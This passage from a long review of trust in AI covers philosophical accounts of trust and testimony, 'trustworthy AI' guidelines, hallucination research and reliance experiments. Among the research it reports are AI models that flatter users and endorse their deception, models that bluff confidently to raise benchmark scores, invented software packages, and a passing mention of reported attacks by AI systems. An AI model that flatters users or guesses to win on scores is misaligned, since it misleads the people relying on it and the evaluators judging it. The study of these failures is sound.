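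Philip Nickel keeps more of Baier's idea. In his view, we trust a system when we give it discretion over something we value, expecting that it will do its job and that it ought to. If it fails, he says, we blame its designers. He therefore rejects the assumption in Ryan's fifth step that whatever we trust must itself be open to blame. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* finds his approach convincing. Viehoff objects that if the designers are the ones who betray us, they must also be the ones we trusted.

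Zanotti and colleagues accept that trust between people may need goodwill or obligations, but they deny that trust in AI must meet the same conditions. They regard these as two notions with a common core, since both involve reliability, require something more, and matter when people are vulnerable. If I climb an old ladder while my colleague Jessie holds it, Jessie's obligation not to let me fall gives me some assurance. With AI, the assurance comes from things like fairness, transparency and human oversight. A skin-cancer model may perform very well in tests and still fail this standard because it works much worse on dark skin.

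These are good things to demand of a model, but Ryan could demand all of them and just call the result reliable and fair AI. Jessie's obligation can also make Jessie hold on when the ladder starts to slip, whereas a fairness test is only evidence about a product. Zanotti and colleagues show that people can sensibly use the word "trust" for machines, but not that they need to.

### Trusting the people behind the system

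Margit Sutrop, whose account Durán and Pozzi include in their survey, holds that trust in AI is really trust in its human designers and developers. This fits Ryan's argument that people who use eBay rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company and its staff. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) also recommends making the people and institutions around AI worthy of trust, not just the artefact.

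The dermatologist can trust the manufacturer to tell her about the model's known weaknesses, and the manufacturer betrays her if it hides one. But trust in the manufacturer can't replace evidence about the model, because honest and well-meaning engineers can build a bad classifier. She may also not know who the engineers are.

Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together form an "extended agent". The scientist takes responsibility for the whole, although the AI part is opaque to her. Colleagues could then trust the pair. Koskinen thinks that this would still challenge the usual picture of trust among scientists. The arrangement is also demanding for the scientist, who has to answer for steps that she can't inspect.

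### Machines that could betray us

Some philosophers discussed in Durán and Pozzi's survey think that trusting AI is undesirable, whether or not it is possible. One argument for this starts from Ryan's account of trust and the supposition that engineers could one day build a machine that meets its conditions. Zanotti and colleagues mention James Moor's idea of a "full ethical agent", which would have consciousness, intentions and free will. Such a machine could arguably deserve trust. But if only something that could betray us can deserve trust, a trustworthy machine would also be capable of betrayal. For most purposes, people would rather have a machine like a lift, which can break down but cannot betray its passengers.

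We accept the risk that friends and doctors will betray us because we get something in return. Ryan imagines a friend who has you promise to keep a secret, then tells you he has a politician locked in his basement. A good person would break the promise and call the police. A machine that could only follow instructions would keep the secret, so there is a case for wanting machines that can judge when to betray our trust.

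The argument also assumes that a machine without moral agency can't do anything like betray us. The attacks by AI systems that Lindsey reports make this doubtful. On Ryan's view, these attacks are betrayals only if the systems had motives for which we could blame them, but that distinction may not reassure people whose computers were attacked.

### Whether a good record is enough

Even if people can trust AI in some sense, it may be wrong to trust a system that nobody can explain. However, Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that no kind of trust appropriate for AI requires explanations. Baron also explains the argument in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio program the Philosopher's Zone.

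Baron sorts accounts of trust into strong and moderate ones. Strong trust involves goodwill or moral commitment. If I trust someone in this sense to look after my cat, I need some understanding of why she would do it, so an explanation of her conduct is necessary. But Baron thinks it is a mistake to trust AI in this way, because current systems don't have the minds it would require. Moderate trust, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude or Nickel's giving of discretion, does suit AI, but it doesn't require an explanation, because good evidence of past performance can be enough.

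Baron imagines somebody who finds an alien device that recommends recipes. Over time, she learns that she nearly always likes them. Nobody could explain the device, even in principle, but it seems fine for her to rely on it. An explanation would make relying on it easier, but Baron doesn't think one is required.

Ning Fan replied to Baron that AI must be explainable to be trustworthy. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, takes the disagreement to be about whether a sound inductive basis, such as a long record of success, can make it appropriate to trust an unexplainable system. Fan holds that the system's opacity rules this out, while Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

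The recipe device is an easy case because its owner finds out about every mistake at dinner, and no mistake does her much harm. The dermatologist gets laboratory results only for the moles she removes. If the model gives a melanoma a score of 1% and she leaves it alone, she may not hear about it for years, if ever, so she learns least from her own experience about the worst kind of error.

Baron can accept all this. It shows that the dermatologist may not yet have a sound inductive basis. A careful trial that follows up the low-scoring moles could provide one. An explanation would be useful but not necessary, since it might reveal a weakness sooner.

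A defender of Fan's conclusion might separate appropriate trust from trustworthiness. Durán and Pozzi describe Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications. Patients who didn't know this may have been reasonable to trust her, but she wasn't trustworthy. Similarly, if a model with an excellent record has a hidden flaw, doctors are reasonable to trust it although it isn't trustworthy. This possibility is a good reason to look for flaws, but it doesn't show that every unexplainable system has one. If a system works well across the cases that matter, it is hard to see why our inability to explain it would make it less worthy of moderate trust.

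Baron thinks that society might choose to give up some efficiency to have systems people can understand. That would be a political choice about how institutions should treat people, and it could be right even if we are justified in relying on opaque systems.

### What officials mean by "trustworthy AI"

Governments use "trustworthy" in a different sense from most philosophers. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which preceded and inspired the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. As Zanotti and colleagues report, the guidelines start from respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They turn these principles into seven requirements:

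- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

Accuracy is only one part of technical robustness, so a highly accurate model can still fail most of the list. Goodwill isn't on the list. The group knew that people don't usually call machines trustworthy, but it wanted to apply the word to the technology as well as to the people and organisations around it. One of its own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

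The official sense of "trustworthy" lets an auditor check a system against a list, but we don't judge whether a friend is trustworthy that way. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) criticise the official sense for this reason in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*. They think that trust grows in relationships over time and that a certificate cannot create it. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy on which people become persons through their relations with others, they want developers to work with communities throughout a system's life.

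Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, also find a conflict with the law, under which an instrument cannot possess trust. Because the vocabulary is already established, they propose reinterpreting it so that trustworthiness belongs to a network of people and technology, in which the people still play a fundamental role.

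Officials also disagree among themselves about what trust is. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among heads of institutes at George Washington University, finds no widespread agreement on a definition and traces this to four worldviews. Technocrats treat trust as something to measure. Others see it as a social contract, a question of who holds power, or something people check in everyday practice. An engineer and a campaigner may therefore both support "trustworthy AI" but want different things from a company.

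### Whether the word shifts responsibility

Viehoff compares accounts that reserve trust for agents with broader ones and finds no clear winner, since each marks a difference that matters in practice. It matters both whether someone has made us a commitment and whether we have stopped checking a machine. The choice between the two senses of "trust" would matter little if everyone knew which one they were using.

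The danger is that people confuse trust with mere reliance. Viehoff borrows Sally Haslanger's distinction between how people define a word and how they use it. Haslanger noticed that her children's school would probably define "parent" as a biological parent but used the word for whoever looked after the child. People may likewise apply "trust" to software in the broad sense while keeping expectations that only make sense for a person.

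Ryan thinks this would help companies, because people who regard an AI system as the thing that earned or broke their trust may pay less attention to those who built and sold it. Pepijn Al has a similar worry, which Amugongo and colleagues repeat in 2026. Under the official definition, a system whose makers could avoid answering for it would not be trustworthy, because accountability is one of the seven requirements. But most people who see the word "trustworthy" in an advertisement have not read the guidelines that define it.

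Ryan, like Amugongo and colleagues, argues that speaking of "trust" in AI could lead people to blame companies less when it fails, but neither paper tests whether it does. Viehoff cites contrary evidence from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people who think AI agents can be trustworthy are no more likely than others to hold such systems fully morally responsible. This doesn't settle the matter, because people could blame a company less without blaming its software more, for example if they saw the failure as bad luck.

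A better test would be to describe the same harmful error to two randomly chosen groups, calling the system "trustworthy" for one and "reliable" for the other, and ask both how much the manufacturer was to blame. Until a study like this finds a difference, the worry about a shift in responsibility is plausible but unproven.

Viehoff adds that refusing to speak of trust in AI has a drawback. If nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust it either, and we can only decline to rely on it. People often have to use systems that they can't understand and that large companies control. Viehoff thinks it is valuable for these people to be able to express suspicion and resentment, which may also push designers to do better.

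Sceptics can recover much of this by directing the distrust at the company. On Hawley's account, the company is the proper target because it has commitments to its customers. A patient who hears that a model for assessing moles does badly on skin like hers can say that she distrusts the manufacturer, which, unlike the model, can feel shame or lose a lawsuit.

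## Believing what a language model says

A patient worried about a mole can now ask a chatbot, and an answer such as "This is almost certainly harmless" reads like something a doctor would tell her. People get most of their knowledge by being told things. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, and they have two main theories of why it works.

According to the first theory, a statement is evidence. If doctors who call a mole harmless are usually right, a doctor's saying so is evidence that the mole is harmless, roughly as smoke is evidence of fire. The listener weighs the speaker's record and motives, along with whatever else the listener knows.

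Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argued that this leaves out what is special about telling. In an example from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, Sang-Hee tells the reviewer that a store closes early tonight. If the reviewer had peeked into her diary and found the closing time there, the entry would have been evidence about the store. When she tells the reviewer, she also freely takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and Moran thinks this assurance is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Edward Hinchman defends a similar view, on which telling someone something is inviting her to trust you.

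The assurance theory explains why people can refer a challenge to the person who told them something. Suppose Sang-Hee tells a reviewer that the store closes early. If somebody doubts this, the reviewer can answer that Sang-Hee said so, without phoning the store, and Sang-Hee then has to defend the claim. On this theory, some of what we know depends on another person being accountable for it.

Jennifer Lackey raises a well-known objection about eavesdroppers. A stranger who overhears Sang-Hee receives no assurance, since she wasn't talking to him, but he seems to have just as good a reason to believe that the store closes early. And an assurance from someone who is always wrong about closing times gives the listener no good reason to believe the claim. So an assurance can't replace reliability, but it can give the listener somebody who owes them an answer if the claim is false.

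### Who gives the assurance when a model speaks

If a chatbot is wrong about a patient's mole, the patient can say "the chatbot told me", but it is unclear who then has to defend the claim.

The model itself is one candidate. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement holds because assertion is a social practice with rules. A language model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second. A user can click a thumbs-down button, and the company may adjust the next version, but that is more like repairing a machine than sanctioning a speaker.

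In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) take a middle position. Under their notion of "quasi-testimony", devices can assert or testify under some conditions, although they differ from people. Some of the differences the paper lists no longer hold. It describes machine assertion as prescripted, restricted to one context and never playful. That fits a station announcement, but a chatbot can compose new replies, work across many contexts and be playful.

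In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that the dispute persists because philosophers disagree about what asserting requires. Artificial utterances fit some conceptions of assertion better than others, so models assert in some senses but not in others. This seems right, but the patient's question is narrower. She wants to know whether anyone has given her their word, and on Butlin and Viebahn's account the model hasn't.

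The company is another candidate. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions", much as a minister uses a spokesman. This account fits an airline's chatbot that states the airline's refund policy. It fits a general chatbot less well, because when a patient asks one about her mole, nobody at the company has an opinion about the mole or knows that she asked. Many companies also print a warning beside the chat that the model can make mistakes, which looks like a refusal to give an assurance, whether or not it protects them in court.

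*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* rejects the proxy solution for another reason: people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots unless they attribute the statements to the chatbots themselves. That leaves a choice between widening the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots, which the paper favours, and denying that their outputs are real speech. But calling a chatbot responsible doesn't give the patient anyone who can apologise to her or compensate her.

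A company could honestly assure her of something more general, such as that its model answers 95% of questions like hers correctly, and she could hold the company to that. But her belief about her own mole would then rest on a statistic, so the evidence theory would apply again. For now, that is the better theory of what people can learn from chatbots, and it makes the error rate very important.

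### Whether models are indifferent to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater think "error" is too kind a word for ChatGPT's false statements. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), they use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. "Soft" bullshit requires only this indifference, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. They hold that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit because the system produces plausible text. They also dislike calling its false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

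This describes the first stage of training fairly well, but it is less convincing for finished models, which companies train further to give correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite research showing that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answer is likely to be correct. In their follow-up study, models declined to answer more often when the instructions raised the penalty for a mistake. A system whose output had no connection with truth could not decline selectively.

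Hicks and his colleagues could reply that such a model is sensitive to truth only because true answers score well. The same is true of many students in an exam, but we don't usually say that a student who writes down what she has learned is bullshitting. The word fits better when she bluffs on questions she can't answer.

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, use the same comparison with exams. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such answers to both stages of training.

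In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If somebody's birthday never appears in the text, a model that has learned only that birthdays are dates will give each of the 365 days equal probability. When it completes "she was born on", it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

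The general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are random errors, and use the model as a judge by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then, approximately,

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements.

The exact version subtracts two terms. One is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays. The other measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. In the birthday example, every date gets the same low probability, so the judge labels them all false. It is wrong on the half of the test that is true, so its error rate is one half. Twice that is 1, very close to 364/365.

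A language model is likely to make more factual errors when many facts appear only once in its training text. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. It should still get Einstein's birthday right, because that date appears so often in the text.

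Good calibration is part of the cause of false statements. A model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated in this sense. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no mistakes, but it predicts text terribly. False statements are therefore inevitable only for a system that imitates text well from limited data.

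The later stages of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but this has only partly worked. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests companies use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores zero, so guessing can only raise the model's score.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

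p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is above 75%. This is the same reasoning that gave the dermatologist her threshold for a biopsy.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 of them and a 30% chance on each of the other 40.

| | Answers everything | Answers only the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69 | 57 |
| Wrong | 31 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
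| Score without a penalty | 69 | 57 |
| Score if a mistake costs 3 | −24 | 48 |

On an ordinary leaderboard the bluffing model wins by 12 points, although it makes ten times as many mistakes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice and declines to answer if its two replies disagree. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, but its correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%, so a company that cared only about accuracy would reject the method. When the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without this method, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't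 know" to every question.

### How often models are wrong in 2026

The tests of 2026 measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly, the best result. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and gives no full answer to the other 9%.

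The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to get right. For Fable 5.2 this is 12 out of 21, or about 57%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. Even if Argon got only half the questions right, about 96% of the answers it gave would be correct, compared with about 87% for Fable 5.2 (leaving aside partial answers). A person who wants as many answers as possible should prefer Fable, but someone who can't check the answers may be better off with Argon. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, however, since the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

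Scoring rules still affect which model looks better. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on an older set of questions. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly, up from 65.4%, but was more likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. The published rates imply that its wrong answers also rose by about 1.8 per hundred questions, so the two models tie on net score. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower.

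Long conversations are harder for models than single questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, now several versions old, made things up in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Errors became more common in later turns because models built on their own earlier mistakes. Progress has been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages each one mentioned did not exist. The best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024. These errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned but the lowest per reply, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

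So nobody can give the patient a single error rate for chatbots. She needs the rate for medical questions phrased the way she phrases them, with the model and settings she uses.

### When to defer to a model that outperforms experts

Suppose she has that figure, and the model does better than most dermatologists. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that an AI system can be an epistemic authority, a source to which laypeople should defer, even if it has no beliefs or intentions and doesn't testify the way human authorities do.

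Philosophers disagree about what deferring to an authority involves. Linda Zagzebski holds that the authority's view should replace the layperson's own reasons, while others hold that the layperson should add it to the rest of her evidence. In simple cases the two views lead to the same action. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a patient answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The model is right and the patient wrong 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of the time. So when they disagree, the model is right in 38 of 41 cases, or about 93%. When they agree, it is right about 97% of the time. The patient's own opinion should slightly change her confidence in the model's answer, but on either view she should accept that answer.

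This changes if she has information that the model wasn't given. If she knows that the dark spot in the photograph is ink from a pen, she should ignore the diagnosis, however good the model's record is. Lackey makes a similar objection to Zagzebski, that a person who has set aside all her own reasons can't notice when an authority says something absurd.

Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems cannot be authorities. In their view, expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack, however accurate their predictions are. But a person who has properly learned to work with an AI system can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, a patient should defer to a dermatologist who uses an AI system well.

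That is good advice when such a dermatologist is available, because she can examine the skin and notice if the patient has asked the wrong question. But someone who has only a highly accurate model and a less reliable hunch should follow the model, whether or not it understands anything. Whether the model understands matters more in unusual cases, where high average accuracy is weak evidence that a particular answer is right.

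*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that, besides being accurate, a system must communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its outputs, and treat users as people whose own knowledge counts. Citations alone don't meet the second requirement, because users have to be able to tell whether a source supports the claim. The first requirement is the most useful to laypeople, because fluent, confident wording makes an answer seem credible whether or not it is right. If a model is right 95% of the time but sounds equally sure about the other 5%, its wording doesn't help users tell when to get a second opinion.

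A layperson can compensate a little by copying the method that Kalai and colleagues tested. She can ask the same question in two separate conversations and distrust the answer if the replies differ. But matching replies may both be wrong.

### Moral advice

Suppose the patient asks whether she must tell her sister about a hereditary cancer risk when the sister has said she doesn't want to know. Deferring to a chatbot seems worse here, even if its advice is good.

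Alison Hills gives reasons for this unease in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her character Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong. She couldn't explain it to anyone, and if someone offered her a leather coat, she would have to ask her friend again. Hills also thinks that a good person acts for the reasons that make an action right. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend said so, she does the right thing without responding to those reasons.

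Paulina Sliwa has defended moral testimony against such worries. People often judge badly when they are angry or have something to gain, and asking a sensible friend may be the most responsible thing they can do. That seems right for hard cases under time pressure. Taking advice is also different from deferring. If a chatbot points out that the sister's children may share the risk, the patient can judge for herself whether this matters, and she may come to understand her situation better.

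Deferring to a model about morality raises a further problem, because nobody can test its moral answers as they would test a mole classifier. No later laboratory result can show whether she should have told her sister. Researchers can measure whether a model agrees with most people or with professional ethicists, but either group may be wrong. The strongest argument for deferring to an opaque system is its track record, so the case for deferring is much weaker for moral questions.

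People still seem to like language models' moral advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues ran two studies for *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). In the first, 501 Americans rated GPT-3.5's explanations of moral judgements more highly than explanations by other Americans. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers who didn't have to live with the consequences. A model trained partly on people's approval might get high ratings even if its advice isn't wise.

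Other experiments tested whether such advice changes what people think. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed 767 Americans an answer that argued for or against the sacrifice. Participants' judgements shifted towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without reading the answer.

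*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a newer study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tested advice about quarrels. The 11 models examined endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, flattering replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. High ratings like those in Dillion's study are therefore poor evidence that moral advice is good.

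## How people rely on AI advice in experiments

People may rate an AI system's advice highly and still use it badly. Researchers study how people use the advice by recording their decisions before and after they see it. They usually call reliance appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures of appropriate reliance. A participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Her switching rate is how often she changes to the correct advice when her own answer was wrong. Her resistance rate is how often she keeps a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Cases where her first answer matched the advice don't count, because they don't show whether she was relying on the AI or on herself.

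Suppose a doctor disagrees with a model about 60 patients. The model is right about 40 of them, and she switches to its answer in 30 of those cases, so her switching rate is 75%. She is right about the other 20 but keeps her answer in only 8, so her resistance rate is 40%. By switching, she gains 30 correct answers and loses 12, for a net gain of 18. If she had followed the model every time, she would have gained 40 and lost 20, for a slightly larger net gain of 20.

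A high switching rate alone means little, since someone who always follows the AI has a switching rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%. Comparing how often people follow right and wrong advice is more useful. This doctor followed 75% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so she was only slightly able to tell them apart. Whether the advice helps her overall also depends on how often the model is wrong. If it were right about 20 of the 60 patients and wrong about 40, then at the same two rates she would gain 15 correct answers and lose 24.

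Many studies use simpler measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move a numerical estimate towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that these measures show how much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to measure whether they rely on it appropriately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best achievable by combining their predictions with the AI's. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), there is still little research on which measures are valid across fields.

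Schemmer and colleagues measured their two rates in 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the advice was wrong by design. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw which words had influenced the AI, as picked out by LIME. These explanations raised the switching rate from 29.6% to 38.9%, while the resistance rate hardly changed, going from 71.9% to 69.5%. So people without explanations followed about 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, which is barely better than following advice regardless of whether it is right. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%. Despite this wider gap, the participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

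### Early experiments on explanations

Before 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one of them, people identified 51% of deceptive reviews correctly on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone identified 87%, so the participants would have done better to copy it.

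Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, higher than either alone. Adding an explanation didn't help, as accuracy was then 88%.

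On the beer reviews and the logic questions, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes there without help, so participants may have learned to be careful.

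*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, reports an experiment that tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

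When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if they had to do something first. Having to do something first also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so making people think first only partly offset the harm from wrong advice. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people did about equally well with either way of showing advice, and better than people without AI. People who reported more trust in the system tended to do worse when it was wrong.

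### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To compare studies that used different scales, they measured differences in standard deviations (g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

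People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. This is plausibly because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the advice is wrong.

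People checking an AI's work are least likely to catch its mistakes on tasks where AI outperforms people, which is awkward for anyone who wants human checks mainly on those tasks.

These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors, but the similar result from an almost entirely new set of studies is reassuring.

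This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That doesn't show that explanations help people recognise bad advice, because if the AI is better than they are, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their accuracy. Studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways too. The Swedish mammography trial also doesn't show how the AI would have done alone.

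### Doctors and a language model that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

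The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Their switching rate was 64.3% and their resistance rate 64.6%, so they followed right advice much more often than wrong advice. They were far better at telling the two apart than the people judging hotel reviews. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of these cases, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer.

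The citations had a large influence:

| | No citation seemed to support the advice | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors switched to correct advice | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Doctors resisted wrong advice | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

When a citation seemed to support the advice, doctors followed it 77% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the doctors often missed this. This is especially worrying because people often recommend citations so that users can check a language model's answers.

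The doctors had good reason to rely on the citations, though these sometimes misled them. On the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise.

The figure for wrong advice with an apparently supportive citation comes from only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't vary the citations at random, so the doctors may have found a passage convincing because they already found CORA's answer plausible. The study had no group that answered a second time without AI, and a second chance alone might have improved accuracy a little. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, which is well behind the best models of 2026. A stronger model would give wrong advice less often, but the study doesn't show whether doctors would catch more of its remaining mistakes.

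### Confidence scores and training

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when it communicated its uncertainty. This makes sense if the uncertainty is well calibrated, because people can then use low confidence scores to decide which answers to check. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants said they used the scores this way, accepting advice only above a cutoff, usually between 80% and 100%.

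Confidence scores don't always help. In *To Trust or to Think*, adding one to the explanation when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Scores also can't help with mistakes the AI makes confidently, which are the ones people most need to catch.

The evidence for training is weaker. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate despite their training in AI literacy. They cite another in which heatmaps, a kind of saliency map, made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses. A doctor can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong. Doctors also have to know their own limits, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) warns that people who overrate their competence may use AI advice badly.

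### Whether doctors lose their skills

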